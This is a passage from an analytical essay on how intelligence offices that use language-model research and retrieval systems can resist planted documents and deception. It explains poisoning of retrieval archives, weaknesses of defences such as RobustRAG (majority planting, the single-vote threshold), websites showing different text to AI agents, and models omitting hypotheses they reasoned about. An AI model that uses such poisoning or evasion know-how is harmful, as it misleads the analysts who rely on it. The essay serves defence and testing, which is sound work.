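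The method can also show an analyst what to look for next. R. V. Jones, a British wartime intelligence scientist, recommended operations that force an enemy to reveal more. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards Australia or New Guinea might have shown that the American carriers had left the area. The Americans ran such an operation themselves when they had Midway report by uncoded radio that it was short of water. The Japanese then signalled that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF, the target in the intercepted plans, was Midway.

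In at least one case, an analyst used ACH to expose a deception without knowing the answer in advance. In March 1990 Libya staged a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta to make the plant seem out of action. Bruce writes that a recent graduate of the CIA's deception course used the method to show that the burn marks were paint and the smoke came from tyres. The discovery was controversial inside the agency, because analysts had already published reports of a real fire.

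### When the model supplies the hypotheses

A model can fill in a matrix much faster than a person, but the evidence on whether such methods improve its analysis is mixed. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 models on 988 cases drawn from research papers, company accounts, computer failures and accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once directly and once with a library of 12 analytic techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another model compared the results in pairs, and its overall ranking closely matched that of human experts.

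Kimi K2.5's rating rose by 88 points with the techniques, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by nearly 60. Opus won 72% of its comparisons without the techniques and 57% with them. The results by subject are more encouraging for intelligence work. In finance, computer failures and accidents, where a model could offer several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 models had a higher average rating with the techniques. In the three scientific subjects, where each model offered only one hypothesis, 12 had a lower rating.

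Zhong and colleagues also found that models sometimes identified several plausible explanations in their reasoning but left some out of the final answer. A model could therefore include an ambush in its reasoning but omit it from the answer the analyst sees. The experiment did not test ACH separately from the other techniques or use deceptive evidence.

If a model draws its hypotheses from the same archive that it later uses to score them, a deceiver can influence both steps. His reports suggest the wrong hypothesis, then count as evidence for it. Even careful scoring cannot identify the true hypothesis if it is missing from the matrix. If Stech and Elsässer had left out the ambush, their figures for May would have given H1 a probability of about 95% instead of 29%. They included an "Other" hypothesis for possibilities that nobody had thought of, but it is hard to say what evidence to expect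 if "Other" is true.

Analysts can reduce this risk by writing their own hypotheses, including at least one that involves deception, before they see the model's list. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built software in which the model can propose claims, evidence and objections, but a proposal changes the argument only when a person accepts it. Four professionals, none from intelligence, tried the system, and the study did not measure whether their conclusions became more accurate.

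### Nosenko and the master plot

Analysts who add deception to their hypotheses risk suspecting honest sources, because a clever enough deceiver could have arranged almost any evidence. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Angleton and others at the CIA suspected that the Soviets had sent him as part of a "master plot" to deceive American intelligence. The agency confined Nosenko for more than three years while it tried to show that his story was false. It later accepted him as genuine, though some officers never did.

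Someone who believes a defector is part of a deception plot can treat his mistakes as flaws in a cover story and his accurate information as bait. If a false defector is as likely as a real one to provide accurate information, that information has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help to clear him. A deception hypothesis is useful only if some evidence could count against it. At Midway, the hypothesis that the radio traffic was false predicted that Japanese aircraft would not find the carriers in the south, so a single sighting would have counted heavily against it.

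The damage continued after the case ended. Bruce writes that by the 1980s senior officers in the CIA's operations directorate considered strategic deception an imagined threat, and that fighting it had already harmed their operations. They resisted new efforts to study it. At a conference of about 75 officials in 1984, Bruce sorted the participants into "believers", "non-believers" and "agnostics", and few if any changed their minds. He worked in the field and wants the CIA to rebuild it, so his account is not neutral. But years of false accusations plausibly made later warnings easier to dismiss.

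An opponent benefits when an office dismisses a true report, because the effect is the same as keeping the information secret. Partial doubt can be enough to help him. Suppose an analyst gives Normandy a 10% chance of being the landing site, and an honest agent is nine times as likely to name Normandy if the landing will be there than if it will be elsewhere. The agent's report should raise the probability to 50%. If the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the enemy planted the report and would have done so wherever the landing was, the probability rises to only 17%.

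Some deceivers encourage analysts to doubt true reports. Stech and Elsässer list a tactic called the double play, in which the deceiver lets the truth appear in a weak or suspicious form so that the target rejects it and trusts the false story more. For example, if a newspaper known for hoaxes names Normandy as the landing site, an analyst may give less weight to an honest agent who later names the same place.

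Automatic flagging could lead agencies to repeat the Nosenko mistake on a larger scale. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest reports and its errors are independent, an honest agent who sends 60 reports has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once. An office that stopped trusting every flagged source would eventually lose nearly all its productive ones, while a new double agent might not have been flagged yet.

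### What a fair test has to measure

A test that counts only how often a system adopts false conclusions gives a perfect score to a system that rejects everything. A fair test needs at least three measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Adoption of the false conclusion | Share of reports endorsing it with the planted documents, minus the share endorsing it without them |
| Change in stated confidence | Probability given to the false conclusion with the planted documents, minus the probability without them |
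| Rejection of honest evidence | Share of true and important reports that the system dismisses or ignores |

The second measure can detect harm that the first does not. If planted documents raise a model's confidence in a false conclusion from 55% to 90%, its answer stays the same, but a commander might act on it only at 90%.

The third measure can show that a defence has merely made a system more suspicious of everything. In FutureBench, telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check its passages reduced its right answers even more than its false ones, so a test that counted only false answers would have made the instruction look successful.

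The testers have to know the truth, so they need staged reports. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses artificial data with a known answer to measure separately whether a model reaches the right conclusion and whether it keeps to that conclusion under pressure. It also warns that choosing models for their capability alone may favour less stable ones. An intelligence office could similarly write one set of reports about an invented army and vary only the planted documents.

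Some of the sets should contain surprising but honest reports and no deception, to show how often the system raises a false alarm. *Attacking Only Half the Data* criticises tests that alter only one kind of text, or that set a new detection threshold for each condition, which hides any rise in false alarms. The office should therefore set one threshold and keep it, then rewrite or translate the honest and planted reports in the same way.

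The test also has to be large. To measure a 5% false rejection rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an office would need about 1,800 honest reports. It should publish separate error rates for honest and planted reports. If half the reports in the test are planted, a single accuracy figure would greatly exaggerate how often a flag is right in a real archive.

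## Designing an analysis system that limits the damage

Even a detector that does well in such a test will miss some planted documents. An office should therefore assume that its archive contains some, and organise its work so that no single false report or enemy-controlled source can decide a conclusion. It can take precautions at every stage, from the arrival of a report to the final review of the draft.

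### Grading reports on arrival

NATO forces and many intelligence services grade reports by the Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F and 6 mean the grader cannot judge. The two grades are separate because a reliable agent can pass on a bad rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. An agent whose cousin heard about tanks from a guard might be a B, but his story would deserve no better than a 3. A model can use these grades only if the software stores them with each passage and includes them in the model's input.

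The system works badly when an enemy has turned a trusted source, because the letter grade mostly reflects past accuracy, which a deceiver can supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest agent's reports are right 90% of the time, while an enemy building up a double agent makes sure that 95% of the agent's early reports are true. Twenty accurate reports in a row multiply the odds that the agent is under enemy control by (0.95 / 0.90)²⁰, or about 2.9. An office that initially put the probability of enemy control at 5% should now put it at 13%, just when the agent's record would earn him an A. The number grade can fail too, since other double agents can provide the confirmation that a 1 requires, so a well-run deception could produce reports graded A1.

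Automatic grading has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues describe AuthRank, which scores sources of cyber-threat intelligence by the links between them, much as a search engine ranks pages. It relies on high-scoring sources being hard to corrupt, so an attacker who edits a respected page defeats it.

Provenance records are probably most useful after the office has exposed a deceptive source. The office can remove his influence from later documents only if it knows which of them used his reports. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defences for RAG, treats such tracing as a separate stage of defence. GroundWork, Vink and colleagues' argument-mapping software, shows one way to prepare for it. It keeps the claims extracted from documents in a layer that later analysis cannot alter, and records the origin of everything that people or the model add. Several analysts can then build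 different arguments on the same material, and each argument remains traceable. Software can record most of these links automatically. Keeping the records discards no evidence, so it mainly requires storage and staff time to fill in what the software cannot record.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

For each report, an office should record the points at which one person could have controlled its content, such as the agent, the officer who recruited him or the telephone line that carried the conversation. The office can then count reports that share such a point as one when it tallies support for a claim. The model should still read all of them, because reports from one source can contain different facts.

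Removing plain copies of reports worked well in the tests by Metales and colleagues, but reworded reports are much harder to link. Finding double agents who take instructions from the same officer depends on counterintelligence work, such as comparing how each agent was recruited and who pays him.

Tracing does harm when it wrongly groups honest sources. If an office counts two honest agents as one source because they share a case officer, it loses the value of the second report, which raised the probability of Calais from 75% to 90% in the earlier example.

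The system also needs to keep open and secret material distinguishable. An agent may read a planted newspaper story and report it as something he heard, and the archive then seems to contain secret confirmation of the story. If the two kinds of material are in separate indexes, the model can answer the same question once from each, and an analyst can see whether the secret reports add anything.

Separate indexes also help keep the office's questions secret. Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a set of 1,001 research tasks that connected private company documents with the public web. A model that saw only the agents' search queries could infer what they were researching and the answers to some private questions. Agents that did the tasks better tended to put more context into their queries and so leaked more. An office could search its closed archive first and have a person approve any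 web searches, though this would cause some delay.

### RobustRAG

A model that reads ten passages together can take its whole answer from one of them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tried to prevent this with a method called RobustRAG, which isolates the passages and then aggregates the answers:

1. The software divides the passages into groups, normally of one passage each.
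2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer has no effect.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Another version builds the final answer word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives when it reads each group.

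The method has a mathematical guarantee, which is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question decided by a vote. Suppose the software retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to "Normandy" and three to "Calais", the planted passage can raise Calais only to four, whatever it contains. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. If three of the ten passages were planted and the genuine ones favored Normandy five to two, Calais could tie.

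When one passage in ten was planted, Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, could guarantee a right answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about the news and 26–38% of questions with short written answers. These minimums hold even against an attacker who knows the whole system. RobustRAG did better against the false documents they actually tried. On the news questions with written answers, it cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 80% to 15%.

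The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted, because the method separates true from false only by counting. If each retrieved passage has an independent 10% chance of being planted, at least five of the ten will be planted only 0.2% of the time. If the chance is 40%, as in the earlier example of an archive that a deceiver had targeted, this happens 37% of the time.

Denial makes the problem worse, because only passages that answer the question have a vote. In the default settings for short answers, the software keeps a keyword if its count is at least

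min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Suppose the enemy has hidden the truth so well that nine genuine passages do not answer the question and one planted passage does. Then n is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the planted answer passes with its single vote. The office could require at least two votes, but it would then also lose a true warning that only one source had provided.

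RobustRAG also separates facts that need to be read together. If one report identifies the division that has received landing craft and another gives that division's location, neither report alone can answer a question about the landing. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

### Later methods and their cost in accuracy

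*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks for contradictions instead of using keywords. The model again answers from each passage separately. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs, and the software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model reads the surviving passages in full, so it loses less detail than with RobustRAG. The guarantee holds when up to one fifth of the passages are malicious, provided that the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction. It becomes reliable only as the number of passages grows. The smaller model was right about 91% of the time on a standard test but only 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

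Shen and colleagues also let the software sample passages according to a reliability score. An intelligence office could use its Admiralty grades for this, but a source graded A that the enemy had turned would then have more influence.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents passages as vectors. In the main test, the software takes every possible set of three passages out of eight, finds the set that lies closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that set's vectors. The method guarantees a limit on how far the average can shift, though not a right answer, and the guarantee requires that more than half of the sets contain no planted passage. Of the 56 sets, 35 are clean if one passage is planted but only 20 if two are, so two planted passages are enough to void the guarantee. In practice the method did well, with attacks succeeding 0–9%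 of the time when about a fifth of the passages were planted.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a separate model read the question with each passage and measures how the passage changes that model's internal state. The software drops passages that change the state in an unusual direction and gives the main model at most half of the passages. When one passage in ten was planted, attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time. When five in ten were planted, accuracy on one set of questions fell to 31%. The paper's guarantee assumes that planted passages are a minority and that they stand out in the internal state, but a false report about an army's position might not stand out.

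All four studies used Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search questions. The table shows accuracy on it when there was no attack:

| Method | Model | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (keywords) | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 56% |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Mistral 7B | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| PRA-RAG | Mistral 7B | 61% | 60% |
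| PRA-RAG | Vicuna 7B | 67% | 53% |
| RAGSentinel | Mistral 7B | 71% | 69% |
| RAGSentinel | Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 71% |

The loss of accuracy depends on the model at least as much as on the method. Quan and colleagues call their method's loss negligible, but with Llama 3.1 it was 7, 15 and 14 percentage points on their three sets of questions. RobustRAG lost one point with Llama 2 in its original evaluation, but when Tan and colleagues tested it, it gained 6 points with Mistral and lost 19 with Vicuna. Some of these studies used only 100 questions per set, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

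RobustRAG took 1.2–3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in its developers' tests. Quan and colleagues measured 3.15 seconds per question for RobustRAG, 0.99 for their own method and 0.49 with no defence. These delays hardly matter to an intelligence office, so the loss of true answers is the more serious drawback.

None of these tests used questions about an enemy's intentions, and the models were small or inexpensive. Shen and colleagues' main results are for prompt injection, though they report similar trends for false documents. Luo and colleagues add that such defences don't cover research that takes several rounds of searching, which is how a deep research agent works.

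The methods also all treat a report's disagreement with the majority as a sign that it was planted, even though the report may be the only true one. This weakness matters more in intelligence than in answering search questions. In 1944, such a defence might have removed an honest report about Normandy because so many false ones pointed to Calais.

An office could adapt the idea by grouping reports by origin, so that twenty reports from one network of agents would produce one answer instead of twenty. The office could also show the separate answers to an analyst instead of combining them. Suppose the intercepts point to Normandy, while the agents' reports and the press both point to Calais. A vote would give Calais, but an analyst who saw the split could ask whether the same enemy might control both the agents and what the newspapers know.

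The system could also repeat the analysis with each origin left out in turn. With 12 origins, this takes 13 runs, including the original. If the conclusion changes when one agent's reports are missing, the system should note in the draft that the conclusion depends on him. This shows the reviewer which source to examine first, but it doesn't prove that he is deceptive, since Israel's decisive warning in 1973 came from one man. These adaptations are inferences from the experiments, and none of the four studies tested them.

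### Checking the draft

A citation for every claim lets a reviewer compare the draft with the original report. That comparison would have caught the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship, but not a planted manifest. Luo and colleagues use "citation laundering" to describe how a false source gains credibility from the many sound citations around it. If one of a draft's 40 citations is to a planted source, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of checking that one. Reviewers should start with the citations the conclusion depends on.

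For web citations, the office should also save a copy of exactly what the agent read. Luo and colleagues point out that a website can recognise a research agent and show it different text from what a person sees. A reviewer who follows the link will then find a harmless page.

Citations also leave the reasoning between evidence and conclusion unexamined. GroundWork stores this reasoning separately as a "warrant", the often unstated rule that makes a piece of evidence relevant to a claim. In the case of Patton's army group, the evidence was radio traffic from Kent, the claim was that divisions were there, and the warrant was that only real divisions produce so much traffic. German listeners recorded the traffic correctly, but the deception worked because the warrant was false. A reviewer who sees a warrant written down can ask how an enemy might make it fail.

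Some of the defences make citation harder. RobustRAG bases its final answer on keywords, and PRA-RAG bases its answer on an average of vectors that matches no document. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of PRA-RAG that gives the model the selected passages as text, which would be easier to cite. With Mistral on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 9% of the time against the text version and 1% of the time against the averaged version.

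A second analyst or model helps most if it uses different sources. Otherwise it may accept the same false documents, as the checking agent in MisKnow-Agent's tests may have done. Suppose an analyst accepts a planted conclusion 40% of the time. If a reviewer with separate sources independently accepts it 40% of the time, both accept it in 16% of cases. If the reviewer uses the same archive and accepts 90% of the planted conclusions the analyst accepted, both accept it in 36% of cases.

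Reviewers can also exclude true reports. If the analyst and the reviewer each independently reject 10% of surprising but true reports, and either can exclude a report, the office loses 19% of them. It is safer for the reviewer to attach an objection and leave the report in.

When the existing evidence cannot decide between the hypotheses, the office should look for new evidence that is much more likely under one than the others and hard to fake. More radio traffic from Kent would hardly have helped the Germans. If it had a 95% chance of appearing with a real army group and a 90% chance with a fake one, hearing it would raise the probability of a real one only from 50% to 51%. Evidence of enough bread deliveries to feed the divisions might have had an 80% chance of appearing with a real army group and a 10% chance with a fake one, so finding it would have raised the probability from 50% to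 89%. These numbers are invented, but the choice of what to look for doesn't depend on their exact values.

It also has to be careful whom it asks, because its questions can help a deceiver, as the German controllers' questions did in 1944. New collection should therefore go through people and sensors outside the suspected network. That can take days or weeks and may put collectors in danger.

### Directive 203

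Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the written standards for American analysts, covers part of this problem by listing possible denial and deception among the factors that analysts can describe when they assess a source. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by an Air Force intelligence staff, asks how to verify that a model's work meets the directive's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. It notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources, but it doesn't propose a test.

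The safeguards serve different parts of the directive, and the evidence for them varies:

| Safeguard | Related standard | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and grading | Describe the quality of sources | Analytic practice | Staff time, and too much trust in a turned source |
| Tracing common origins | Describe the quality of sources | Experiments for copies, practice for coordinated sources | Honest sources wrongly counted as one |
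| Separate answers from separate groups | Explain uncertainty, if the analyst sees the disagreement | Experiments on factual questions | Extra computing and the loss of lone true reports |
| Citation of each claim | Separate evidence from judgment | Analytic practice | Reviewers' time |
| Review with different sources | Consider alternatives | Analytic practice | A slower draft and more rejected true reports |
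| New collection | Name indicators that would change the judgment | Analytic practice and historical cases | Days or weeks, and risk to collectors |

Two of the directive's requirements conflict with these safeguards. Analysts must use all available sources, but RAGSentinel discards at least half of the retrieved passages even when nobody has planted anything. An office that uses such a filter should let analysts see the discarded passages. Analysis must also be timely, so no office can run every check on every draft. It would make sense to reserve the slowest checks for judgments that could lead to the use of force or are hard to reverse.

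### A team that plays the deceiver

Xiang and colleagues warn that defences often look strong because they were tested against weak attacks. An office can reduce this risk by having a separate team try to deceive it. The team should know how the system works, since a capable enemy may find out. Quan and colleagues designed attacks around the details of their own defence, which raised the attackers' success rate on one set of questions from 8% to 11%. Those attackers still had no access to the filtering model, so a better-informed enemy might do more damage.

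Luo and colleagues recommend that every test state what the attacker can do and what he knows. An intelligence office could start its exercises with a deceiver who can only publish on the open web. Later exercises could give him one double agent, then several agents and a radio net, and finally some knowledge of how the office is reacting to his story. The team should also practise denial by withholding genuine reports from the exercise archive, because if it only adds false ones, the analysts will always have the evidence they need to find the truth.

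Some exercises should contain no deception, as in tests of a detector, and the analysts should not know which. The organisers can count false conclusions and rejected true reports. They can also tell the analysts halfway through that one source was under enemy control, then measure how long the office takes to find and correct everything that used that source's reports. This tests the provenance records as well as the people.

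A few successful defences are weak evidence that the office is hard to deceive. If the team fails to deceive the office in ten independent exercises, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 60 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. Full exercises with analysts are too expensive to run that many times, but the office can run the model's part of the work hundreds of times on staged reports and use the full exercises to study what people do with the model's drafts.

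The exercises need their own copy of the archive, because a staged report that gets into the real archive would mislead the office just as a document planted by an enemy would.
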